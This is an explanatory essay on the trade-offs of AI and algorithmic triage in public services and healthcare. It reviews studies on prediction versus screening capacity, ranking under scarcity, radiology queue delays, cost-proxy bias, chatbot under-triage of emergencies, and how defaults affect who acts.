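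An office that wants to find more of the worst-off people could screen more people or buy a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two by how much each increases the share of the worst-off people a system finds. Its prediction-access ratio is the gain from screening slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. If the ratio is 2, screening more people is the better value unless it costs more than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

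In the mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 for most realistic systems. Better prediction helps more mainly when the existing prediction model explains almost nothing, or when both that model and the capacity are already close to perfect.

They also tested the idea on records of German jobseekers, about 15% of whom were long-term unemployed, meaning out of work for more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening the 10% of people with the longest predicted spells found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening the top 25% found 56%. So about 28% of the people added by the wider screening were at risk, compared with one in 20 in the made-up office.

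Extra reading may therefore do much more good in practice than in the illustration, at least where the model is this weak. But at the illustration's prices, the office would still refuse to do it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume a planner who cares about finding people in need, and leave open what happens when finding them does little for the planner's own budget.

### What the illustration takes for granted

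The illustration assumes that contests succeed. If the office upheld only half of them, 80 mistakes would stand in A and 95 in B.

The example also assumes that missed people know they were passed over. If only half of them found out, the number going without would again be 80 in A and 95 in B. Recorded errors would fall to 25, so the system would look twice as accurate. The gap between the groups would shrink from 30 to 15, but only because people in A had lost some of their advantage. If nobody found out, all 200 missed people would go without, half of them in each group.

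People often don't find out that a decision has been made about them. According to *Conceptualising Contestability*, the AI Now Institute, a research group, has reported that states using algorithms failed to notify people of decisions or gave them too little information about how to appeal.

In the illustration, contesting is free and an uncorrected mistake costs everyone the same $1,000. But the 40 people in A who won might each have lost a day's pay to contest, and missing a payment does more damage to a household with no savings. If people in B are poorer as well as less likely to complain, the real gap is wider than the table shows. Real miss rates and contest rates may also differ between groups, which could widen or narrow the gap.

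### When there is less to go round

In the illustration, the gap between the groups appears only after triage, when some people contest the result and others don't. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that a ranking can create a gap between groups even if it makes no mistakes. They compare two simple ways of sharing out something scarce, such as shelter beds, among people an agency has sorted into categories.

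Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until it runs out of places. People in the categories above that point are certain of a place, and people in the categories below it have no chance. In the category where places run out, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people in it. A triage cut-off works in the same way.

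Under weighted shares, a category with weight w gets a fixed share, w/W, of the places, where W is the sum of all the weights. If there are B places and n people in the category, each person's chance of getting one is wB/(nW), up to a maximum of 1.

A group's rate is the average chance of its members. Suppose a top category and a lower category each contain 100 people. Group X has 99 members in the top category and one in the lower, and group Y has the reverse. The table gives each group's rate under strict ranking, and under weighted shares that give 70% of places to the top category and 30% to the lower.

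| Places | Strict ranking: X and Y | X's chance ÷ Y's | Weighted shares: X and Y | X's chance ÷ Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.5% and 50.5% | 2 | 99.5% and 45.6% | 2.2 |
| 110 | 99.1% and 10.9% | 9 | 76.6% and 33.4% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 99% and 1% | 99 | 69.6% and 30.4% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9.9% and 0.1% | 99 | 7.0% and 3.0% | 2.3 |

Under strict ranking, as the agency cuts places from 150 to 100, people in X go from being twice as likely as people in Y to get a place to being 99 times as likely. Moon and Guha conclude that such gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce. But a formula in their appendix implies that once only the top category gets anything, further cuts affect both groups in proportion and the ratio stays flat. The ratio still has no upper limit, because the share of a group in the top category can be arbitrarily small. If X and Y were equally large and the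 top category held 999 members of X and one of Y, the ratio would be 999.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives a different impression. With 10 places, X and Y are less than ten percentage points apart, which may look tolerable to an official. Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for a place may care more about the ratio of the two rates, which is plausible, but they did not ask anyone.

Strict ranking also exposes people to changes unrelated to their own cases. If one more person joins a higher category, the chance of a place falls by 1/n for each of the n people in the category where places run out.

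Weighted shares keep the ratio steady, but with 100 places, 30 people in the top category go without while 30 in the lower category get one. If the ranking reflects need, the agency has passed over people who needed a place more.

Moon and Guha's example uses October 2024 counts of people in shelters in a large North American city, and ranks families ahead of single adults for housing. Refugees were more likely than others to be in families. With housing for 5% of people, refugees had a 5.5% chance of getting it and everyone else had a 4.4% chance, which made refugees' chances 26% higher. Giving 70% of the housing to families and 30% to single adults cut that advantage to 13%. Both gaps are much smaller than the theoretical extreme because both groups included many families. The model covers only one round of allocation and has no appeals. If the group with fewer people in the top category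 also contests decisions less often, the two disadvantages add up.

### Waiting behind the flagged patients

In a hospital's radiology department, someone eventually reads every scan, so withholding attention by default means delaying it. Over the past decade, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI devices that flag scans for early reading, most of them built to detect a single condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), by Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA, models what happens to the other patients in the queue.

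In the model, scans arrive at random times and one radiologist reads them. The software changes the order in which the radiologist reads the scans, but not how fast. If reading a scan takes 30 minutes on average and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the model's formulas give an average wait of two hours in a first-come, first-served queue.

Now suppose software flags a quarter of the scans, and the radiologist finishes the current scan before starting a flagged one. Flagged patients wait 30 minutes, and everyone else waits two and a half hours. The average wait is still two hours. A patient with an emergency that the software fails to flag waits five times as long as a flagged patient, and half an hour longer than without the software.

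The researchers then simulated patients with three brain conditions, using the average accuracy of FDA-cleared devices. When the software flagged only blocked arteries, patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, waited longer. Their added wait was shorter than the time saved for patients with blocked arteries. But once the software raised false alarms on more than about a fifth of the scans that showed no blocked artery, the patients with blocked arteries saved less time and the delay for the others grew to around 50 minutes. When the researchers added a second device for subdural haemorrhages, both groups waited less than they would have without AI.

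The third test added patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain. The simulated hospital had no device for this condition, so most of these patients were queued behind everyone its two devices had flagged. They waited significantly longer than they would have without any AI, even though the researchers ranked their condition as more urgent than a subdural haemorrhage.

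Some patients with subarachnoid bleeds benefited because the subdural device, which examines the same kind of scan, flagged them by mistake. When the researchers let that device raise more false alarms, it flagged so many of these patients that, as a group, they saved time instead of being delayed.

A manufacturer that tested its device only on patients with the target condition would not detect any of this. Patients can't contest it either, because someone with an unflagged bleed can't know that other people's scans moved ahead, and the hospital never issued a refusal that it could reverse.

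Nobody has yet checked the multi-device version of the model against a real hospital, although an earlier single-device version matched clinical data. The researchers assumed a single radiologist in order to estimate the largest possible savings and delays. A department with several radiologists on shift would probably have smaller delays, but those delays would still fall on patients whose condition has no device.

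## Whom does AI triage miss, and would an ordinary queue have found them?

In the simulated hospital, patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited longer because no device checked for their condition. A triage system can also miss people because its makers trained it to look for the wrong thing. The best-documented example predates today's chatbots and involves extra care for Americans with several long-term illnesses.

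### Predicting bills in place of illness

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated health needs a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients the software scored in the top 3% for enrolment. It asked doctors to consider the programme for patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles. It did nothing about patients with lower scores, so they received no refusal that they could contest.

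Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer version by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

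The software did not use race. The problem came from what its makers trained it to predict. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so they used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in.

Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and runs up $12,000 in bills, while the other can't get time off work, skips appointments and runs up $10,000. Software that predicts bills accurately will give the second patient a lower score. In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

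An auditor who compared the scores with the bills would have passed the software, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs. Like the complaint records in the made-up benefits office, spending records undercount people who had trouble getting attention.

Doctors made the final choice for most patients, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had picked the sickest in each band, 26.9%.

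Changing the target did much more. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% in the model that predicted total costs, 21.0% in the one that predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% in the one that predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This last model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model, so a hospital that cares mainly about its budget could have a reason to keep the biased target.

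The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The paper describes a plan to build this into later versions of the product, but patients benefit only when hospitals install them.

Optum, the manufacturer, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading" because hospitals also rely on other data and on doctors' expertise, according to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. The enrolment figures suggest that doctors' expertise didn't help much. Obermeyer said the problem affected the whole industry. The researchers offered other organisations free help, according to *Research Insights* from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The consulting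 firm Milliman (2020) began testing its own risk model for the same bias on Medicare records.

The study's records are more than a decade old, and its figures do not describe the software that hospitals use today. But a newer model can make the same kind of error if it is trained to predict a stand-in for what it is meant to identify. For example, a model trained on a benefits office's past awards would miss people whom staff had wrongly turned down.

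### Two kinds of mistake about urgency

In emergency care, over-triage means treating a case as more urgent than it is, and under-triage means treating it as less urgent than it is. Under-triage causes a missed case when it puts someone who needs attention below the cut-off.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) measured both with 112 invented psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The cases were split evenly among four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. A language model turned each case into a message that a patient or relative might send, and each chatbot assigned it one of the four levels.

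The chatbots gave 786 wrong answers, 763 over-triage and 23 under-triage. All 23 under-triage errors involved emergencies, and the chatbots made them on 5.5% of the 415 emergency messages for which the researchers had answers. Each time, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true under-triage rate for emergencies like these could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%, because the test had only 28 different emergencies.

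When the chatbots missed an emergency, their explanations often mentioned that the person was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, but they gave a lower rating because there was no active suicidal intent, violence or other familiar sign of an emergency. They also reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so an office whose staff reviewed only the cases where the chatbot was unsure would have missed every one.

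OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, made more dangerous mistakes in an earlier test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that the system under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, again by advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 mistakes concerned one patient with worsening asthma, so the result isn't a general miss rate. The system made no such mistakes in 128 responses about textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

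In both tests, the people most at risk were those whose emergencies looked atypical. ChatGPT Health also changed its advice depending on how others described the problem. In borderline cases, its advice changed 3.3% of the time between otherwise comparable versions, but 13.3% when the message said that family or friends had played the symptoms down. Most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable, and only about half of all changes were towards less urgent care. But someone whose family tells them not to make a fuss is also less likely to seek a second opinion.

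A patient whom a hospital nurse under-triages may still be in the building when they get worse, but someone whom a chatbot under-triages at home may just wait, and no institution has a record of the case. Both tests gave the systems clear written descriptions, and the psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words. Real people often leave out important details, so the miss rates in practice could be higher.

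Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two language-model tools on 10,030 cases from real hospital records, one using only a prompt and the other a prompt and rules. The prompt-only tool under-triaged 13.1% of cases and the tool with rules 29.8%. Both did worst with the most urgent patients, under-triaging 67.1% and 85.1% of them. When the prompt-only tool under-triaged these patients, it nearly always put them just one level too low, which would still place them ahead of most other patients. The tool with rules put 45.1% of them at least two levels too low, where they would wait with people in much less danger.

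### The price of missing fewer

A system that flags more people will usually miss fewer of those who need help, but it will also raise more false alarms. Staff then spend limited attention on people who don't need it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that, among the 15 chatbots, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent, but they set different cutoffs between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's cutoffs, accuracy improved on reworded messages about the same cases, and the chatbots still caught as many emergencies. So some of the false alarms were avoidable, although the researchers did not test the new cutoffs on new cases.

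Suppose a crisis service receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 20 are emergencies and 200 can wait a day or two. At the chatbots' average rates, the system would mark about 19 of the emergencies for an immediate call, along with about 95 people who could wait. If the staff can make only 60 immediate calls and can't tell which of them are emergencies, they will reach about 10 of the emergencies. A stricter system that flagged 50 people, including 16 emergencies, would identify fewer emergencies, but the staff could reach all 16.

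Noora Health, a non-profit that trains families to care for mothers and babies after they leave hospital, runs a service for new mothers in India that shows the trade-off in practice. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, and software marks the ones that look like emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora replaced its original system, a language model with a list of danger signs. In the new version, the model only picks out symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and ordinary software then applies rules that Noora's clinicians wrote. For instance, burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

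The charity tested the systems on 427 real messages, including 147 that its clinicians labelled as emergencies. It also tried giving the rules directly to the language model. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Recall | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 83 | 64 | 44 |
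| Language model with clinicians' rules | 83.7% | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| Language model finds symptoms, software applies rules | 81.0% | 119 | 28 | 73 |

The new system caught 36 more emergencies than the original and raised 29 more false alarms, which seems well worth it when a missed case could be a dying baby. Giving the rules directly to the language model caught four more emergencies than the new system but raised 14 more false alarms. The test was too small to show which of these two versions is better. Noora chose the new system, which uses separate software, because clinicians can trace each mistake to a symptom or a rule and fix it.

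One emergency the new system missed during development involved a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167. The software identified the symptom correctly, but the relevant rule applied only to women enrolled as having a high-risk pregnancy, and she had enrolled under general health. People whose records are outdated or in the wrong category are likely to face this problem in any system that relies on stored details.

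Noora began using the new system in June 2026. It has since sorted 152,421 questions and flagged 28,535 as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The real messages may have been easier to sort, or busy nurses may have left some false alarms unmarked. The charity reports no increase in missed emergencies, but it relies on nurses to report them. It plans to check the nurses' corrections, and a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp service will measure patient outcomes.

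The rules that helped in India came from clinicians who had studied the service's own messages. In Heerschap and colleagues' test, the tool with rules did worse on under-triage and at best slightly better on over-triage. So a better system can reduce one kind of mistake without adding many of the other, but adding rules doesn't guarantee this.

### Does the patient's background change the answer?

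Hospitals are interested in open models, which they can run on their own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on 352 visits to a children's emergency department. Each model first rated a case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers then added a single phrase, for example that the patient was uninsured or needed an interpreter, and asked for a new rating. They had instructed the models to ignore such facts.

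Google's medical model MedGemma-27B-IT changed its answers 41% of the time, mostly towards less urgent care. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller general model, did so 16% of the time, and 5% after the researchers trained it further on triage cases. Neither greater size nor medical training reliably made a model more stable. The researchers excluded one of the ten models from the bias analysis because it kept giving different answers to the same question.

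The changes did not always hurt disadvantaged patients. The original Qwen model raised the urgency in 15.6% of cases when the patient was described as homeless or having unstable housing, and lowered it in 18.2% when the patient was described as having stable housing. It also lowered the urgency more often for patients with commercial insurance than for uninsured ones.

Some of these shifts may be reactions to extra text. The same model changed its answer 19% of the time when told that a patient spoke English, and 26% of the time when told that the patient needed an interpreter. The gap between those figures is a better guide to bias than either figure alone. Some of the changed answers may also be correct, since the model's first answer may have been wrong.

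The result most relevant to rationing is that even the version with extra training lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when told that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend. A patient in equal danger could therefore get a lower priority at the times when low-priority patients wait longest.

Commercial chatbots may behave differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health's advice, but their test was too small to rule out an effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients 17.0% of the time and white patients 14.3% of the time, and the data were consistent with a true gap of up to about 14 percentage points.

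### The queue that critics leave out

These tests mostly compare the software's answers with ones doctors agreed were correct. Without the software, patients would face a nurse, a telephone line or a queue, all of which miss people too. Aljohani and colleagues note that earlier studies found emergency staff often misjudge urgency and assign urgency levels that differ by patients' race, language and insurance.

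A first-come queue treats everyone who joins it the same, but does nothing for people who don't join. It favours people who can phone at eight in the morning, stay on hold and call again the next day. The New Yorkers who reported fallen trees three times as fast as others would do well in it.

In England, people usually reached therapy through a general practitioner (GP), so those whose disorders GPs did not notice never entered the queue. *Access to psychological therapies amongst patients with a mental health diagnosis* cites an estimate that primary care detects only about half of mental health disorders. According to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*, GPs historically referred fewer than 5% of patients with anxiety or depression to an evidence-based psychological treatment.

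Depressed people who have not consulted a GP may be disproportionately Black or Asian. *How can we successfully recruit depressed people?* describes a treatment trial that let people volunteer without going through a doctor. In that trial, 24 of 67 Black participants and 19 of 48 Asian participants had not consulted a GP, compared with 62 of 313 white participants. The numbers are small, and people who volunteer for a trial may not be typical, but a system that only re-sorted GP referrals would not have reached any of the participants who had not consulted a GP.

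Other routes into care could also be hard to use. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, found that getting access took more resources and perseverance during the pandemic than before. In *Seeking help for mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, people who turned to National Health Service (NHS) phone lines or emergency mental health services often felt let down. Some said that staff assessed them but then could not offer help. Both studies cover the pandemic, so getting help is probably less difficult in ordinary years than they suggest.

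Older software can miss emergencies too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the NHS's online symptom checker, which follows fixed rules. The NHS checker missed one of five emergencies, a sudden form of glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots sent that patient to the emergency department, but they also treated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, while the NHS checker got it right. Five emergencies are too few to show which is safer.

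Noora's figures show roughly who gains and who loses when software replaces arrival order. If nurses answered the 427 test messages one at a time in order of arrival, an emergency would on average be 214th in line. If they answered the 192 flagged messages first, the emergencies among them would move up to about 97th on average, and the 28 emergencies that the software missed would fall back to about 310th. Most women with an emergency would get an answer sooner, and the average position for all emergencies would improve to about 137th.

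An ordinary queue would have reached the 28 missed women earlier than AI triage does. Noora's nurses answer every message, so these women would still get a reply. A service that closed unflagged messages unread would leave them without one.

### A trial in which triage did no harm

The strongest evidence for AI triage comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

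Finding more cancers doesn't prove that a system misses fewer, so researchers followed two groups of women for two years, one screened with AI and one without. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 82 cases against 93. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it. Doctors correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups.

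ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial doesn't establish that. Its results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse than normal screening, and they succeeded.

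The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, in which case finding them early was a benefit, and others might never have harmed the woman.

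The trial also tested a mild form of withheld attention. A radiologist still read every woman's mammogram, and women whom the software rated as low risk lost only the second reader. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms. It also can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of marking suspicious areas, which may have made the single readers better, and its results don't cover women who don't attend screening.

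### A chatbot at the entrance

Software can also help people reach the queue. NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England, lets people refer themselves without seeing a GP. Some of its services added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* explains that the chatbot collects contact details, checks eligibility and asks standard questions about symptoms, then attaches the answers to the referral for staff. The chatbot makes applying easier, and staff still carry out the assessment.

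A 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues covered 129,400 patients at 28 services, half of which had introduced the chatbot. Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. The increase was particularly large among minority groups, including bisexual and non-binary people. Non-binary people especially valued being able to ask for help without a person there to judge them, an unusual case in which people needing care preferred less human attention at the first step.

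The study was not randomised, so services that chose the chatbot may have differed in other ways. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, the researchers matched services on earlier referrals, recovery rates and waiting times, and compared the chatbot only with online forms. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means the study does not show how the chatbot compares with a phone line. People who struggle to use websites would have been at a disadvantage in both groups.

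A referral also doesn't guarantee treatment. In 2023, according to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*, 1.8 million people had referrals to Talking Therapies, 1.2 million attended a first session and fewer than 700,000 attended a second. If referrals rise but the number of therapists doesn't, everyone may wait longer, including the people the chatbot brought in.

The evidence since then is thin. In *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, decided that services could use Limbic Access and a similar tool from the company Wysa while researchers gathered more evidence. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, most of the existing data came from the services' routine records or from the companies, and none of the data on Wysa's tool compared it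 with anything else. *An evaluation of the use of automated chatbots within one psychological therapy* (Mutale, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2026) covers only one provider, so it can't show whether the national gains have lasted.

### What decides who gains

The Swedish software was built to find cancer, and its target matched that purpose because a later diagnosis can confirm whether a woman had the disease. The match was much looser in hospitals that wanted to find sick patients but predicted their bills. Offices that sort claims or complaints often have to rely on similar substitutes because nobody records need directly.

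The effect on patients depends just as much on what the software replaces. In Sweden it replaced a second reader, and in England a web form. In the Medicare trial it came with a new approval step, so even accurate software made some patients wait longer. A system that misses a fifth of emergencies may be better than a queue in order of arrival but much worse than a nurse who reads everything right away.

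Both comparisons depend on someone counting the missed cases. Obermeyer and colleagues could count them because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests for patients with low scores as well as high ones. The Swedish researchers could count them because they followed every woman for two years, whether or not she reported a problem. A benefits office could estimate its missed cases by sampling unread files, but it would also need to know how long people with serious problems waited before the software arrived, which is hard to reconstruct once the old queue has gone.

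## Who acts when doing nothing leaves them worse off?

Researchers know a good deal about how often people override a default that harms them, but nearly all the evidence comes from pensions, subscriptions and shopping, and none of it from AI triage.

### Why defaults hold

Overriding a default takes effort, and even a little effort deters many people. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work For Selection Markets*, found that minor hassles sharply reduced take-up of health insurance among low-income Americans who would otherwise have been uninsured. Those who dropped out were younger and healthier, so some needed insurance less, but they were also poorer.

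Many people also never think about the choice. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2024), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large payment card network to study what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. The customer then has to renew any subscription charged to the old card to keep it. At all ten subscription services in the study, far more people cancelled in those months than in others. Most of them could have cancelled a month earlier, so they had probably not been paying attention.

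People may also take the default as advice. A patient who sees one treatment already ticked on a form may assume that the doctors recommend it. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had more influence when people read them as a recommendation, or as the way things already were.

### The Suntasia letters

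Most research on defaults can't show whether people keep a default by mistake or because they prefer it. A worker who keeps the standard pension contribution, for example, may be happy with it. In *Knowing when to Quit*, Letzler, Sandler and colleagues (2017) found a case in which hardly anyone could have been happy with the default.

Suntasia was a telemarketing firm in Florida. Its callers pretended to work with the customer's bank, offered free gifts and asked the customer to "confirm" an account number. According to *Bad choice design can be particularly harmful for less educated individuals* in LSE Business Review, the caller read out the first nine digits, which are public, and the customer supplied the rest. Suntasia then charged the account every month for membership of discount clubs until the customer cancelled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection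 agency, sued in July 2007. The FTC (2009) estimated that Suntasia took about $172 million from up to a million people.

The FTC called the volume of complaints close to a record. It collected more than 5,000 formal complaints, only about one for every 200 customers, and found thousands more letters in the company's own files.

While the case went on, the court had to decide what to do with current subscribers. The FTC wanted to cancel every subscription unless the customer asked to keep it, and Suntasia wanted every subscription to continue unless the customer cancelled. The court divided subscribers by enrolment date. People who had enrolled before 1 February 2007 stayed subscribed unless they phoned or posted a form, and people who had enrolled after that date lost their subscriptions unless they asked to stay. Both groups received the same five-paragraph letter about the lawsuit, apart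 from the lines that explained the default.

Very few customers had ever used any of the benefits, so nearly all of them would have been better off cancelling at once. Automatic cancellation ended 99.8% of subscriptions, but fewer than 37% of the people who had to cancel for themselves did so. Letzler and colleagues put the gap at 63.4 percentage points. The people who had to act had subscribed for longer and had already let more charges go by, so they may have been less attentive from the start, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

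The researchers also compared neighbourhoods by income and education. Before the lawsuit, when nobody had received a letter, people in poorer and less educated areas were 2.3 percentage points, or 30%, more likely to cancel than people in better-off areas. This implies that roughly 10% cancelled in the poorer areas and 8% in the richer ones. Once the letters went out, the pattern reversed among people who had to act, with those in better-off areas 6.5 percentage points more likely to cancel.

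So poorer customers weren't generally more passive. This may be because an unexplained charge is easier to spot, and hurts more, when the balance is small, whereas a dense letter about a court case is easier to deal with for people who are used to official post. In Bloomberg View's *Don't Underrate the Power of the Default Option* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that people may not have opened or understood the letter, or may have had more pressing things to deal with. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they describe neighbourhoods, not individual customers' incomes.

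The gap between neighbourhoods was only about a tenth of the gap between the two defaults. Even in the better-off areas, most people who had to act did nothing. Automatic cancellation worked for almost everyone, and it helped poorer areas more because more people there would otherwise have stayed subscribed.

Escaping future charges didn't bring back the money already lost. The average customer had paid $239, and in January 2010 the FTC began posting refund cheques of about $40 each to more than 356,000 people.

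### Who moves with the default

In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) measured each person's income, education and knowledge and asked, across six studies, whether nudges have more effect on people with less money or less relevant knowledge. A nudge changes the way someone presents a choice while leaving the prices and information about the same, and a default is the best-known kind.

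In the first study, 825 people from an online panel answered five questions about money, each with a mathematically correct answer. One question was which of three credit cards would cost least for someone who only makes the minimum payment. For each question, the researchers randomly preselected the correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and participants knew they could switch.

People answered 71% of the questions correctly when no answer was preselected. A correct default raised that to 78%, and a wrong one lowered it to 62%. The effect was more than twice as large for people in the bottom half by socioeconomic status (a combination of income, education and occupation) as for people in the top half. When the researchers accounted for financial literacy and skill with numbers, the difference by status nearly disappeared. Knowledge therefore seems to matter more than income, but the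 researchers didn't assign either at random, so they can't say that knowledge was the cause.

The participants did not expect the effect. They guessed they would get 65% right with a correct default and 64% with a wrong one.

Later studies mostly had similar results. In one, people answered questions about protecting themselves from COVID-19, and a correct default raised accuracy from 64% to 72%. The gain was more than four times as large for people of below-average status. In another study, of panel members and business students, status made no difference to the effect of defaults, but the effect was more than five times as large for people with below-average financial literacy. Overall, Mrkva and colleagues estimate that nudges typically had two to five times as much impact on people who were below average in status, knowledge or numeracy.

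Most of these were survey questions with a dollar or two at stake. One study used survey data on real pensions, from 753 Americans whose employers had enrolled them automatically. Around half had kept the default contribution and investments, and people of lower status were more likely to have done so. Nobody can say whether keeping the defaults was the right choice for them. The researchers note that the usual default contributions of 3% to 6% of pay are probably too low for many people, so some of those who opted out may have chosen to save more.

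### Are poorer people harder to nudge?

Mrkva and colleagues also discuss the opposite prediction, which they attribute to a 2018 paper by Roberts, that poorer people are "nudge-proof" because they have less freedom to act and can't respond to a nudge even if they want to. For example, putting vegetables at the front of a shop does little for a family that can't afford them or lives far from the shop. Mrkva and colleagues accept that their results may not hold where people face constraints like these.

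The evidence on food is mixed. *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps* reports that moving dishes around on a menu shifted orders about equally across income and education levels. *Can nudge interventions targeting healthy food purchases in real-world grocery stores reduce* pools four trials in which nudges had no measurable effect on how much fruit and vegetables people bought, whatever their education.

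Part of the disagreement disappears after considering what the nudge requires of people. Automatic cancellation required nothing of Suntasia's customers, so it worked for people with no time or energy to spare. The letter to the other group required a phone call or a form, and people in poorer areas responded to it less. People with little freedom to act are less likely to respond to a reminder, but also more likely to be stuck with a bad default. If Roberts is right about the constraints poorer people face, an office that closes files unread should worry more about those people.

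### How large is the effect?

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, written as d. Suppose half of people would choose an option when it isn't preselected. Making it the default would raise that share to roughly 75% if d were 0.68, and to 55% if d were 0.12. Both values of d come from serious attempts to measure the effect of defaults.

The higher figure is the average across the 58 studies, covering 73,675 people, in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Several of those studies found no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. A later review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, gives an average of 0.58 for defaults, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00, based on only 14 results.

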